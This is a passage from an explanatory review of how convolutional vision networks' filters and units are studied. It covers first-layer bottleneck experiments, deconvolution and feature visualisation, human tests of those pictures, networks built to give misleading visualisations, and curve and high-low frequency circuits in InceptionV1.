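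Filter size may explain part of the conflict. A 3 by 3 colour window contains 27 values, and 64 random filters produce 64 different weighted sums of them, which is enough to recover all 27 before rectification. An 11 by 11 window contains 363 values, too many for AlexNet's 96 filters to preserve in full. Overlapping windows make up for some of the loss, but the choice of filters still matters more than in a VGG network. The finding that a network can do without trained first-layer filters may therefore hold only for small filters.

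### A narrow layer near the input

Changing a network's architecture affects its filters more than changing the labels does. Everything the eye sends to the cortex has to pass through the limited number of fibres in the optic nerve. Lindsey, Ocko and colleagues (2019), in *A Unified Theory of Early Visual Representations from Retina to Cortex*, imitated this bottleneck in a network trained on greyscale CIFAR-10 images. Two convolutional layers represented the retina, and up to four more the ventral stream. All the layers had 32 units except the second, the retina's output, whose width varied. The filters were 9 by 9 pixels.

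When the second layer had 32 units, most of them had oriented receptive fields. When it had four, two or one, their receptive fields had a centre and an opposing surround, and most units in the next layer had oriented receptive fields. With the smaller second layer, the network thus developed the two kinds of receptive field in the same order as in the cat.

Lindsey and colleagues checked this by showing each unit bars at every angle. They divided the unit's strongest response at its preferred angle by its strongest response at the perpendicular angle. A perfectly round field would give a ratio of 1, and fields made of random noise averaged 1.97. In the network with a one-unit bottleneck, the average was 1.56 in the narrow layer and 3.05 in the layer after it. The narrow layer's fields therefore did more than lack a clear orientation, since they were rounder than noise.

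The oriented units mostly took their input from centre-surround units lined up along each oriented unit's preferred edge, as Hubel and Wiesel had proposed for simple cells. When a second narrow layer followed the first, as the geniculate body follows the retina, both layers had centre-surround units, and oriented units appeared only in later layers.

A convolutional layer with one unit has few outputs and only one kind of filter, so either restriction might have produced the centre-surround fields. To separate the two, Lindsey and colleagues let the filter vary across the image while keeping the number of outputs small. Centre-surround fields still appeared, in two groups, one with excitatory centres and one with inhibitory, so the small number of outputs was evidently responsible.

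The result agrees with the single-filter layer in LGN-CNN, which also developed a centre and a surround. It shows that a bottleneck is enough to produce such fields in a classifier, but not that a bottleneck is the reason retinas have them. Atick and Redlich had derived centre-surround fields from whitening in the presence of noise, without a bottleneck. When Lindsey and colleagues added noise and a penalty on activity to their network without a bottleneck, its units stayed oriented. The model is also biologically unrealistic in its first layer, where the units had no clear structure.

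The number of layers after the narrow layer also affected its responses. When more layers followed, the responses were closer to a weighted sum of the pixels and preserved more of the image. When fewer followed, the early layers had to do some of the sorting into categories, so the responses were less linear and made the categories easier to tell apart directly.

### The bottleneck in colour

In *How Convolutional Neural Network Architecture Biases Learned Opponency and Colour Tuning*, Harris, Mihai and Hare (2020) repeated the experiment with colour images. They trained 2,490 networks in nine settings and tested each unit with gratings and with plain fields of different hues. A unit counted as opponent if some stimuli raised its response above its response to a black image and others lowered it. They set no minimum difference, so a unit that was only slightly inhibited still qualified.

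In networks with a narrow bottleneck, almost all the units in the bottleneck layer were both spatially and colour opponent, while most units in the next layer were neither. That next layer is a poor match for V1, where cells tuned to spatial patterns are often colour opponent as well. Wide networks had similar mixtures of unit types in every layer.

Harris and colleagues found no opponent units in networks with ordinary random starting weights. When they drew random weights with the same average and variance as trained ones, some opponent units appeared, but without the division between layers, so that division comes from training.

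The units' colour preferences depended on both the training images and how those images were encoded. Most opponent units compared green with magenta, two extremes of the red, green and blue scale. When Harris and colleagues rotated every hue in the training images by 90°, these preferences moved to the extremes nearest to the rotated colours. The preferences of a smaller group shifted by exactly 90°, from orange-red to green, so they came from the colours in the photographs. Colour axes that depend on how the image file encodes colour, such as green-magenta, are weak evidence that the filters resemble the brain.

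The division between layers was much weaker with larger images. On ImageNet images of 128 by 128 pixels, it appeared only partially and only with the narrowest bottlenecks. These networks labelled 5 to 20 per cent of images correctly, so poor training might have been the reason. But networks trained on another set of large images, with six kinds of scene, reached up to 80 per cent and still showed the division only when the bottleneck had a single unit. The sequence from centre-surround to oriented fields may therefore result partly from using small networks and small images.

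### Thirty-two separate streams

AlexNet's split across two processors had separated colour from orientation. In *Acquisition of similar properties by filters in the same stream*, Tamura (2025) extended this idea by dividing the first layer of a similar network into 32 streams of two filters each. The streams merged in pairs from layer to layer until two remained. Tamura trained 16 copies of the network on ImageNet from different starting weights.

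Two filters in the same stream tended to be alike, although the design did not require this. In all 16 copies, filters' selectivity for orientation and colour depended on how soon their streams merged, and it differed least between filters in the same stream. Preferred angles followed this pattern in 11 copies and preferred hues in eight. In one stream, for example, the two filters preferred angles less than half a degree apart, but their phases differed by 154°, so one responded roughly where the other was inhibited. Such a pair can detect edges of both polarities despite rectification.

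Similar pairs also appeared when the streams stayed separate through all the convolutional layers, so merging the streams doesn't cause the pairs. But many filters in that version stayed flat, with no pattern.

Neighbouring cells in the visual cortex of primates often share a preferred orientation or colour, and Tamura suggests that such grouping helps a network or a brain perform its task. To test this, he removed one stream at a time. Accuracy fell further, on average, when the two filters in the stream had similar degrees of selectivity, but the relationship was weak (average correlations of −0.27 for orientation and −0.34 for colour). The drop did not depend consistently on whether the two filters preferred the same angle or hue.

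Removing a stream removes both of its filters, so the test measures how much the pair contributes, not whether grouping them helps. A stream with two well-formed filters may simply contribute more than a stream with one well-formed filter and one poor one. Rearranging trained filters among the streams and retraining the later layers would test grouping more directly.

### A learning rule without error signals

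All the networks with altered wiring learned by backpropagation from object labels. Grinberg, Hopfield and Krotov (2019), in *Local Unsupervised Learning for Image Analysis*, replaced both in the first layer. Their filters compete for each patch v of an image, and a filter w changes by

Δw = εg(v − (w · v)w)

where ε is a small learning rate. For the filter with the strongest response, g is 1, and the filter moves towards the patch. For one lower-ranked filter, g is a small negative number, and that filter moves away. For all the others, g is 0. The term (w · v)w keeps the filter's length close to 1. Nothing in the rule depends on a label or on any later layer.

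Most of the resulting filters were black and white and responded to edges, corners, the ends of bars or spots. A sizeable group responded to colour and was less selective for orientation. Grinberg and colleagues compare this division with one in V1, where patches of colour-sensitive cells lie among cells selective for orientation, but they call the comparison metaphorical. Training without labels or backpropagation therefore still produced the broad division into oriented and coloured filters, though Grinberg and colleagues say that their filters look very different from AlexNet's.

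The filters were nearly as useful as those from ordinary training, at least on a small task. A shallow network on CIFAR-10, with only its final classifier trained on labels, had an error of 27.8 per cent, compared with 27.1 per cent for a network of the same size trained throughout by backpropagation. With filters of several sizes, the errors were 23.4 and 22.6 per cent respectively. The gap was wider on ImageNet pictures reduced to 32 by 32 pixels, where the errors were 84.1 and 79.7 per cent.

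These comparisons do not isolate the effect of the learning rule, because Grinberg and colleagues also scaled every patch to the same length before filtering it and raised the responses to a high power. The networks trained by backpropagation did neither. The scaling probably had a large effect of its own. On CIFAR-10 images mostly covered by artificial shadow, the error was about 28 per cent with the scaled patches and more than 50 per cent in the standard network.

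### What the labels still change

Labels can affect the first layer when they depend on simple properties of the image. Chowers and Weiss sorted the CIFAR-10 images by how strongly one component appeared in them, divided them into ten equal groups and used the group numbers as labels. In their example, the correlation between the resulting profile and the profile from random labels dropped to about zero. Ordinary object categories barely correlate with any single component, which is presumably why true labels and random labels usually lead to such similar profiles.

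This experiment also goes beyond the theory. The formula assumes that labels are uncorrelated with a component's value, which can be positive or negative, but the new labels depended on the component's strength, regardless of sign. The simple linear network would therefore probably not have detected the connection. Real networks, which have rectification, evidently can.

The task may also affect how many units become colour-opponent. When Harris and colleagues trained their networks to read house numbers in street photographs, spatially opponent units were still common in the narrow layer, but colour-opponent ones were much rarer. This may be because colour is of little use for reading digits, but the photographs also differ from those in CIFAR-10, so the images themselves might be responsible.

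Object recognition is thus at most a minor cause of the first layer's general character. The variances of image components and the gradual progress of gradient descent are enough to explain its preference for intermediate frequencies. Wiring strongly affects which kinds of filter develop and where. The best explanation for the filters' orientation is still the sparse structure of edges in photographs, which none of these experiments removed. The labels may matter more for finer properties, such as the narrow tuning that Parthasarathy and colleagues found after ordinary training.

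A first layer that resembles V1 is therefore poor evidence that a network recognises objects as a brain does. A network that has only memorised random labels can have nearly the same energy profile, even though it can't recognise objects. The task's effects are easier to find in the deeper layers, where Yosinski and colleagues found features that did not transfer.

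## Visualising deeper layers and testing the pictures

The weights of deeper layers, like those of the second layer, can't be printed as pictures of what a unit detects. Rectification and pooling block different units for different photographs, so a deep unit has no fixed pattern of excitation and inhibition over pixels. Researchers have to study it through particular images, for example by tracing a fifth-layer unit's response to one photograph back through the network to estimate how much each pixel contributed.

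### The images that excite a unit most

The simplest method is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and keep the few that excite the unit most. Because a unit responds at many positions in each photograph, the researcher ranks the photographs by the unit's highest response in each and crops the top few to the unit's receptive field. In ImageNet's validation set of 50,000 images, the top nine make up about 0.02 per cent.

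These crops are real inputs, and the same ranking can also supply images that excite the unit only moderately. But a crop doesn't show which of its contents excite the unit. Dogs' eyes nearly always appear in dogs' faces, so nine crops of dogs' faces could belong to a unit that responds to eyes, faces or fur.

### Projecting a response back to pixels

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, tried to isolate the part of each crop that caused the response. They passed a photograph through the network, chose one response and set all the others in that layer to zero. They then worked back to the pixels with a "deconvolutional" network, which reverses each layer in three steps.

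The first step undoes the pooling. Max-pooling discards the position of the largest value in each block, so Zeiler and Fergus record these positions during the forward pass and use them to put the values back. Next they set any negative values to zero, because the network's rectified responses are never negative. Finally they multiply each remaining value by the filter that produced it and add the results together in the layer below. They repeat these three steps until they reach the pixels.

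This example applies the procedure to one row of pixels, using the filter −1 0 1 and pooling in pairs. Each image contains a thin bright line.

```
                     line at pixel 3        line at pixel 4

image                0   0  10   0   0   0     0   0   0  10   0   0
filtered, rectified 10   0   0   0             0  10   0   0
pooled              10   0                    10   0
unpooled            10   0   0   0             0  10   0   0
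projected          -10   0  10   0   0   0     0 -10   0  10   0   0
```

Each projection is a dark-to-light edge because this filter responds only to the left side of the line, and the projection leaves out the part of the image that didn't contribute. The pooled values are the same in both columns, so the difference between the projections comes entirely from the recorded positions. Some of the detail in such a picture therefore comes from the photograph rather than the unit. Zeiler and Fergus say that a projection resembles a small piece of the original image.

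### What the projections showed

Zeiler and Fergus applied this to a network much like AlexNet. For each of a random selection of units in layers 2 to 5, they showed the nine strongest projections beside the matching crops. Second-layer units responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours, and third-layer units to text and to textures such as mesh. Fourth-layer units were more specific to categories, and some responded to dogs' faces or birds' legs. Some fifth-layer units responded to whole objects in varying poses, such as keyboards and dogs.

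The projections sometimes corrected the impression that the crops gave. For one fifth-layer unit, the projections highlighted the grass in the background of all nine crops, which otherwise seemed to have little in common.

To check the projections, Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the response of the network's most active fifth-layer unit. The response dropped when the square covered the region shown in the projection, so the method had found the right region. The test doesn't confirm the projection's details, because a crude outline of the same region would also have passed. In one of their three examples, the most active unit responded most strongly to the writing on a car, but the network's classification depended more on the wheel, so a clear picture of what a unit responds to doesn't by itself explain how the network recognises the car.

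Zeiler and Fergus also used the pictures to find problems in AlexNet's first two layers. The first-layer filters covered very high and very low spatial frequencies but few in between. (Chowers and Weiss later found a preference for intermediate frequencies in VGG networks, but VGG's 3 by 3 filters are too small to detect the low frequencies that AlexNet's can.) The second-layer projections contained spurious patterns caused by aliasing, which occurs when samples are too far apart to capture the stripes in an image. With AlexNet's stride of 4, stripes that repeat every five pixels look the same as stripes that repeat every 20.

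Zeiler and Fergus shrank the first-layer filters from 11 by 11 pixels to 7 by 7 and reduced the stride from 4 to 2. A stride of 2 samples the image closely enough to follow five-pixel stripes. The second-layer projections became cleaner, and fewer first-layer filters stayed blank. The correct label was missing from the top five predictions for 18.1 per cent of validation images in their copy of AlexNet and 16.5 per cent in the new network. Zeiler and Fergus had also joined up the connections that AlexNet split between two processors in its later convolutional layers, so the changes to the filters may not account for the whole improvement.

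### From edges to objects

Zeiler and Fergus saw a hierarchy in their pictures, and the progression from edges to textures, parts and then objects soon became the standard account of what convolutional networks learn. A 2015 review of deep learning in *Nature* and the textbook by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville helped establish this account. It also fit the comparison with the brain, since Hubel and Wiesel had imagined higher-order cells that would respond to whole forms.

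The pictures are weaker evidence for this account than its popularity suggests. Part of the order across layers was inevitable, because a unit in an early layer receives input from too small an area of the image to respond to a whole dog. The descriptions of what units respond to are also subjective. Hadji and Wildes called this a major limitation, since the people judging the pictures are usually the same researchers who invented the method. The grass unit is in the layer that supposedly represents objects, and Zeiler and Fergus didn't count how many units fitted each description.

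They also tested the layers without relying on visual judgement, by training a simple classifier on the responses of one layer at a time, using a different collection of photographs with 101 categories. Its accuracy rose from 44.8 per cent with the first layer to 76.6 per cent with the fourth and 86.2 per cent with the fifth. Information about categories evidently becomes easier to extract with depth. This doesn't show that units in the middle layers represent parts of objects, because the same would be true if they responded to mixtures of features that nobody could name.

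### Synthesising an image

Both methods so far depend on someone having photographed what the unit prefers. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues instead searched among all possible images in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009). This method is now called activation maximisation or feature visualisation. They used it on networks trained without labels, and Simonyan and colleagues applied it to convolutional classifiers in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013).

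The aim is to find the image

x* = arg max [a(x) − R(x)]

where a(x) is the unit's response to the image x, and R(x) is a penalty, or regulariser, for images of an unwanted kind. The search usually starts from random noise. Backpropagation calculates how the score would change with each pixel, and every pixel then shifts slightly in the direction that raises it:

x ← x + η ∂(a − R)/∂x

where η is the size of the step. This is like training, except that the weights stay fixed and the image changes.

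For a first-layer filter with weights w, before rectification and with a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared pixel values, the gradient with respect to the image x is w − 2λx. This is zero at x = w/(2λ), a scaled copy of the weights. Activation maximisation therefore extends the usual pictures of first-layer filters to deeper layers. But a deep unit's response can have many separate peaks, and each search finds at most one, so a different starting image may lead to a different picture.

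Without a strong regulariser, the method mostly produces noise. *Feature Visualization* (Olah et al., Distill, 2017) describes how the image fills with fine, meaningless patterns that excite the unit strongly but don't occur in photographs. These patterns seem to be related to adversarial examples, which are images made to mislead a network. Pooling and strides larger than one probably contribute to the noise, because they leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient.

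One remedy is to penalise fine detail. A common penalty, total variation, adds up the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. The row 0 10 0 10 0 10 has a total variation of 50, while the same values reordered as 0 0 0 10 10 10 have a total variation of only 10. Blurring the image after each step has a similar effect. Both methods also weaken real edges.

Another remedy is to shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly at random before each step. Fine noise excites the unit only when it lines up exactly with the filters, so these changes suppress it but preserve larger shapes. Researchers can also restrict the search to images from a second network trained to generate realistic pictures. This gives the most photographic results, but makes it hard to tell what came from the unit and what from the generator.

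Olah and colleagues also change the steps the search takes. They describe the image by its spatial frequencies instead of its pixels, and scale the frequencies to have equal energy, which amounts to whitening. The maxima stay the same, but the search tends to reach different ones.

Olah and colleagues argue that synthesis has an advantage over photographs because it separates what causes a response from what merely accompanies it. An image synthesised for a unit that detects eyes should show eyes without the rest of the dog. But a single synthetic image can also mislead. For one unit, the search produced what looked like the top of a dog's head, with both eyes. Olah and colleagues then generated several images together, using a search that favoured differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, and they concluded that the unit mostly detects the texture of fur. One of the photographs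 that excited it showed a spoon with a similar texture and colour. Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018) used a similar search to find which changes to an image leave a unit's response intact. For some units, such as one that responded to cats, foxes and cars, the varied images had no common theme.

### How well people can use the pictures

Whether a picture explains a unit depends partly on the people viewing it. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) measured how well people could predict a unit's response after seeing pictures that strongly activate it. They used GoogLeNet, also known as InceptionV1, and generated the synthetic images with the method of Olah and colleagues.

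In each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly excited a unit and nine that excited it least. These reference images were either all synthetic or all photographs. The participant then had to decide which of two new photographs excited the unit more. Guessing would be right half the time. The ten participants in the first experiment were right in 82 per cent of trials with synthetic references and 92 per cent with photographs. They were also more confident with photographs, and their correct answers were 3.7 seconds faster on average.

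A second experiment with 23 people found a wider gap, 72 per cent against 91 per cent. Experts did no better than lay people. Units that researchers had picked as especially easy to interpret were not significantly easier than random ones. This is evidence against the suspicion that published pictures are unrepresentative.

The test favours reference images that look most like the two images participants choose between. Those two were photographs, which may have given photographic references an unfair advantage. Borowski and colleagues reply that the purpose is to explain how units behave on photographs. Their reply is fair, but a participant could still match a photograph by its general subject without knowing what drives the unit.

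In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) took a photograph that strongly excited a unit and covered part of it with a plain square. They tried every position for the square and kept the copies that produced the highest and lowest responses. Participants had to choose the copy that excited the unit more. Because both copies show the same scene, general resemblance is little help. If synthetic images isolate what causes a unit to respond, they should be most useful in this task.

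Fifty people recruited online took part in each condition. The table compares their percentages of correct answers with those from Borowski and colleagues' first experiment.

| Reference images | Which photograph? | Which covered copy? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Close to 50 | 60 |
| Synthetic | 82 | 67 |
| Photographs | 92 | 66–67 |

Participants scored about seven points higher with synthetic images than with no references, but no higher than with photographs. Showing both kinds together didn't help either. Always choosing the copy with the main object uncovered would have scored 63 per cent, so participants could have achieved most of their score without knowing anything about the unit. The square had a fixed size and sometimes couldn't cover exactly the part that mattered, which may have made the task harder whichever references participants saw. Still, the experiment doesn't support the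 claim that synthetic images are better at revealing causes.

Newer networks are no easier to interpret. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the first kind of test on 767 units from nine networks, with more than 1,900 participants. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million, and two had been trained on 400 million images instead of about a million. With photographs as references, people scored about 80 per cent for every network. They scored lower for ConvNeXt and the vision transformer than for GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old. Photographs helped more than synthetic images for all nine networks.

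In seven of the nine networks, how easily people could predict a unit's responses depended little on its depth. This is consistent with the progression from edges to objects, but it is not evidence that units become easier to understand as they come closer to representing nameable objects.

All these scores come from the photographs in the collection that produced the most extreme responses. When Zimmermann and colleagues drew the test photographs from around the 99th percentile of a unit's responses, accuracy dropped sharply with photographic references and fell almost to chance with synthetic ones. They checked whether the strongest responses formed a separate cluster, which might have had a different cause, but the responses tailed off smoothly. The pictures thus help people recognise the few images that activate a unit most strongly, but are much less informative about the rest of its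 behaviour.

### Networks with misleading pictures

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested the method without human participants. They built networks that classify photographs normally but give false visualisations. Suppose that F is a unit for feathers and D a unit for doughnuts. They added a detector E, trained to output 1 for a photograph and 0 for noise or a synthetic image, and wired the units together like this:

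B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F − k(1 − E))

A = B + C

where k is a very large number. For a photograph E is 1, so B is zero and A copies the feather unit. The search for a synthetic image begins with noise, so E is 0, C is zero and A copies the doughnut unit. The search then climbs towards a doughnut, and E stays at 0 throughout because the image never looks like a photograph. Geirhos and colleagues did this for every unit in the last layer of InceptionV1, and its accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. With a small change, they could make the visualisations show the Mona Lisa.

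Their second trick, which needed no detector, was to add filters that stay inactive until a unit's response exceeds the highest value a photograph can produce. Synthetic images usually excite a unit far more than any photograph does, so they activate these filters. With the filters added to another network, ResNet-50, all 512 units in one layer gave nearly identical pictures, and the network's accuracy did not change.

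Nobody is likely to have tampered with an ordinary network in this way, although an outside auditor could not rule it out. More importantly, both tricks work because networks can process synthetic images differently from photographs. Geirhos and colleagues looked for such a difference in an unaltered InceptionV1. They synthesised an image for each category and compared every layer's response to it with the layer's responses to photographs. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same category and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different categories.

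The synthetic images scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers, meaning that a synthetic cat was about as similar to photographs of aeroplanes as to photographs of cats. The scores rose only in the last third. Some difference from photographs is harmless in the earliest layers, since synthetic images have odd colours and textures. A difference in the middle layers is more worrying, because those layers supposedly detect parts of objects. However, the test used only the category units at the end of the network, and a picture of a middle-layer unit involves fewer layers, so there are fewer chances for error.

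Geirhos and colleagues also proved that the highest and lowest points of a function say little about the values in between. Take two units that look at two pixels, p and q, each with a brightness from 0 to 1:

```
                    both black   both white   p white, q black

0.5 p + 0.5 q           0            1             0.5
0.9 p + 0.1 q           0            1             0.9
```

The two units have the same best image, the same worst image and the same responses to both, but they respond differently to the third image. The theorem generalises this to neural networks. For any unit, there is another with the same extremes. Someone who knows only those extremes will predict the responses of at least one of the two units no better than by always guessing the midpoint of the response range. Exact predictions are possible only for very simple functions, such as a straight line with a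 single input.

The pictures can still be informative in practice, although the proof rules out a guarantee. The participants who were right 82 per cent of the time had learned something from them, presumably because the units in trained networks are not like the awkward cases in the proof. The result for weighted sums also depends on which images are allowed. If the limit is on total contrast instead of the brightness of each pixel, as it was for the printed first-layer filters, the two units in the example have different best images. This exception doesn't apply to deeper units, because they aren't weighted sums of pixels.

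### The pictures as labels

Researchers who use these pictures can accept much of this criticism, because they treat a synthetic image as a first guess at what a unit detects and as one piece of evidence among several. Olah and colleagues had revised their label for the supposed dog's head after generating more images, and had then checked it against photographs. They had also warned that feature visualisation alone would never give a satisfactory understanding of a network.

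Geirhos and colleagues similarly recommend using the pictures to explore a network but not to confirm a claim about it, and always combining them with other methods, including photographs from the data set. They add that someone with access to the network can also manipulate which photographs excite a unit.

Combining the two kinds of picture solves only part of the problem. Both show what excites a unit most, so even if they agree, the label may be wrong for the thousands of images that excite the unit moderately. To test the label, researchers need to use images from the whole range of responses, or change an image and check whether the unit's response changes as the label predicts.

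Recent work has made the pictures clearer. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) attributes the method's limited use to its reliance on tricks and its poor performance on deeper networks. It presents MACO, which fixes the strength of each spatial frequency and adjusts only the phases, so it needs no generator network. *VITAL* (2025) steers the search towards images that produce internal responses distributed like those to real photographs. Its images show objects more cleanly and with less repetition than MACO's, but complex spatial arrangements remain difficult. A clearer image may be easier to name, but the name doesn't necessarily predict the unit's ordinary responses any better.

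*SALVE* (2025) applies activation maximisation to features from a sparse autoencoder rather than to individual units. The autoencoder is a second network that re-describes a layer's responses with few active elements at a time. Using these features may help when units respond to several unrelated things, but the search uses the same kinds of penalty and random shifts as before, so pictures of features need the same tests as pictures of units.

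Such tests are expensive with human participants. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that covering GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a cheaper alternative, in which language models write explanations of units or features and automated procedures check them. Automation could let researchers test each explanation on moderate activations as well as extreme ones.

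## Which features deeper layers contain and whether they recur

Starting in 2018, researchers at OpenAI spent thousands of hours studying individual units of InceptionV1, using the network's weights as well as pictures. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) drew three deliberately speculative claims from this work: networks consist of meaningful features, the weights between features form circuits that people can understand, and similar features and circuits form in different networks. They call the last claim universality, and they define a feature as either a single unit or a weighted combination of units in one layer.

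### The first five layers of InceptionV1

The OpenAI group sorted all 1,056 units in the first five layers into families, using synthetic images, photographs and each unit's connections to the layers before and after it. The group studied some units for months and others for a few minutes. It suspected that some families were real but described many as categories of convenience.

| Layer | Typical units |
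|---|---|
| 1 | Gabor-like filters and colour-contrast filters |
| 2 | Units like complex cells, colour contrast with more tolerance to position |
| 3 | Lines (about a quarter of the units), corners, tiny curves, textures |
| 4 | Curves, small circles, triangles, absence of colour |
| 5 | Object boundaries, larger curves, spirals, fur, crude heads |

InceptionV1's first-layer filters are untidier than those of the other networks the group examined. InceptionV1 predates batch normalisation and other methods that make deep networks easier to train, so the error signal may have been too weak when it reached the first layer.

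The catalogue broadly fits the familiar progression from edges to objects, but simple and complex features can occur in the same layer. The fifth layer has detectors for small heads alongside simple colour units with a centre and a surround, and many of its units have no simple description. A unit's label can also differ from how later layers use it. For example, the layer after the triangle detectors seems to use them mostly to detect several edges at once, whether or not the edges form a triangle.

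### How a unit comes to resemble a complex cell

Gabor filters in the first layer nearly always come in pairs, with one filter the negative of the other. The second layer can add the two together. Here are the rectified responses of a simple edge filter and its negative:

```
                   dark to light         light to dark

row of pixels      0  0  0 10 10 10     10 10 10  0  0  0
filter -1  0  1    0 10 10  0            0  0  0  0
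filter  1  0 -1    0  0  0  0            0 10 10  0
sum                0 10 10  0            0 10 10  0
```

Each filter detects one polarity, and the sum detects both. If u is the response before rectification, the sum is

max(0, u) + max(0, −u) = |u|

Combining a pair of opposite filters to get |u|, where u is the response of one filter before rectification, removes the dependence on polarity but not on position. As a grating drifts past, u varies as the cosine of the grating's phase, so |u| still falls to zero twice per cycle. Adding a second pair, offset by a quarter of a cycle, keeps the total above zero, because |cos φ| + |sin φ| always lies between 1 and 1.41. InceptionV1's complex-cell-like units take input from several Gabor filters with similar orientations, including opposite pairs.

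Hubel and Wiesel proposed a similar mechanism for the cat, but theirs combined simple cells at staggered positions, whereas InceptionV1's second layer combines different filters at the same position. The OpenAI group could also read the connections directly instead of inferring them from responses.

Recordings from a mouse's visual cortex, combined with an electron-microscope map of its wiring, provide some evidence about real connections. In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) used these data to estimate how much an image could change while still exciting each neuron in 706 connected pairs of V1 neurons. On a scale from 0 for an ideal simple cell to 1 for an ideal complex cell, the receiving neuron scored on average 0.16 higher than the sending neuron, compared with 0.14 higher in control pairs, whose branches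 ran close together without connecting. This supports the general idea that tolerance builds up from one neuron to the next, but the effect is small, and the pairs were not specifically simple cells connected to complex cells.

### Curve detectors

Ten units in InceptionV1's fifth layer respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at a different angle. Olah and colleagues chose them as a test case because they lie between edge detectors, which almost everyone accepts, and detectors of ears or faces, which many researchers doubt. They give seven lines of evidence:

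1. Synthetic images optimised to excite the units contain curves.
2. Photographs that excite a unit strongly contain curves at the expected angle. Those that excite it moderately tend to contain imperfect or tilted curves.
3. Drawn curves excite the units near the expected angle, whatever the background. Straight lines and sharp corners don't excite them strongly.
4. As a photograph that excites one unit turns, that unit gradually stops responding and the unit for the next angle takes over. Together the units cover the full circle.
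5. The weights leading into the units contain a recognisable method for detecting curves.
6. The units that receive their output detect shapes with curves in them, such as circles and spirals.
7. A version with hand-set weights responds much like the original.

The evidence from images resembles what a physiologist could collect from a cell. It is more thorough than a few pictures of extreme responses because it also covers the middle of the range. One member of the group sorted more than 800 photographs by hand without seeing how strongly a unit had responded to them, and his labels matched the strength of the responses well. They matched less well for weak responses, which are far more common. When the group weighted each photograph by the strength of the response, clear and imperfect curves accounted for only 55 per cent of the total. Some of the remainder may be labelling errors, since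 closer inspection revealed faint curves in many of the other photographs. A barely visible change to a drawn curve can also alter a unit's response dramatically.

The weights provide a different kind of evidence, because they show how a curve detector produces its response. Each detector takes much of its input from simpler curve detectors in the layer below, through a 5 by 5 grid of weights. The weights along an arc are positive for simpler detectors that prefer the same angle and negative for those that prefer the opposite angle. The detector therefore responds when short pieces of curve line up to form a longer one, and pieces that bend the other way suppress it. The whole pattern of weights rotates with the detector's preferred angle.

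This description simplifies the network. Olah and colleagues acknowledge many smaller weights whose role they don't understand. The 5 by 5 grids also combine two successive layers and leave out the rectification between them.

Rebuilding the units tests whether the simplification leaves out anything important, because a copy based on a misunderstanding of an essential step should fail. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) set the weights of a small network by hand, following the method they had found in InceptionV1. They then tested both networks on drawn curves with many radii and angles, and the responses were approximately the same.

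The successful copy and the weights together are good evidence that InceptionV1 uses much the same method to detect curves. The copy alone would prove only that the method can detect curves, since two networks can produce similar responses in different ways. The comparison used drawings rather than photographs, and it doesn't show how much InceptionV1 relies on curves to name an object.

### The case for universality

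Olah and colleagues begin their argument for universality with the first layer. They call it "a widely accepted fact" that networks trained on natural images learn Gabor filters there. They suggest that if later layers also have meaningful features, it would not be surprising for those to recur as well. If the same features form in several layers, they suggest, it would be natural for them to connect in the same ways.

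The analogy makes universality plausible but doesn't establish it. The statistics of photographs largely shape the first-layer filters, but later filters act on the output of earlier layers, which leaves more room for networks to differ. Yosinski and colleagues had already found that the upper layers of a network like AlexNet were partly specific to the task it was trained on.

Olah and colleagues wrote that "the only evidence we can offer today is anecdotal" on whether features recur across networks. They had seen curve detectors in InceptionV1, AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network, and in networks trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet. They warned that two units can respond to the same photographs without detecting the same thing. A detector of fur and a detector of dogs' bodies would be highly correlated, for example. They said a proper test would involve identifying the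 same features in many networks and then checking that the same pattern of weights connects them.

Curve detectors also respond slightly to short lines that stick out from the curve at right angles. The OpenAI group offers several explanations for this but doesn't favour any of them. The same detail appears in many networks, including some trained on images of places. This is more persuasive evidence that features recur than the curve detection itself, because anyone might expect a vision system to detect curves. The group also mentions a neuron in macaque V4 whose preferred synthetic image was a circle with lines sticking out of it, but regards this as weak evidence.

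### High-low frequency detectors

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes a more surprising family of fifteen units in InceptionV1's fourth layer, which respond to fine detail on one side of the receptive field and coarse patterns on the other. In photographs, this contrast often appears where an object in sharp focus meets a blurred background, as with the feathers on a hummingbird's head. The units also respond to changes in detail that don't mark the edge of an object.

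Their input comes mainly from two groups of third-layer units, one that responds to fine textures and one that responds to coarse ones, both largely regardless of orientation. For a detector that prefers fine detail on the left, the calculation is roughly

r = (H_left − H_right) + (L_right − L_left)

where H is the response of the fine-texture group on each side and L that of the coarse-texture group. If the left side is purely fine (H = 1, L = 0) and the right side purely coarse (H = 0, L = 1), the result is 2. If both sides are equally fine, it is 0. If the sides change places, it is −2, which rectification turns into 0. This is the arrangement of an edge filter, with fineness of texture in place of brightness.

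In the fifth layer, object-boundary detectors combine high-low frequency detectors that respond to high frequencies on opposite sides, much as the second layer combines Gabor filters of opposite polarity. Of the 20 fifth-layer units with the strongest weights from high-low frequency detectors, eight help detect boundaries.

Similar units exist in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a residual network, always between 29 and 33 per cent of the way through the layers. In AlexNet, InceptionV3 and a residual network, their input weights also separate into a fine group and a coarse group. This partly meets the test Olah and colleagues asked for, since it compares circuits as well as units, but it covers only one family of features and a few networks.

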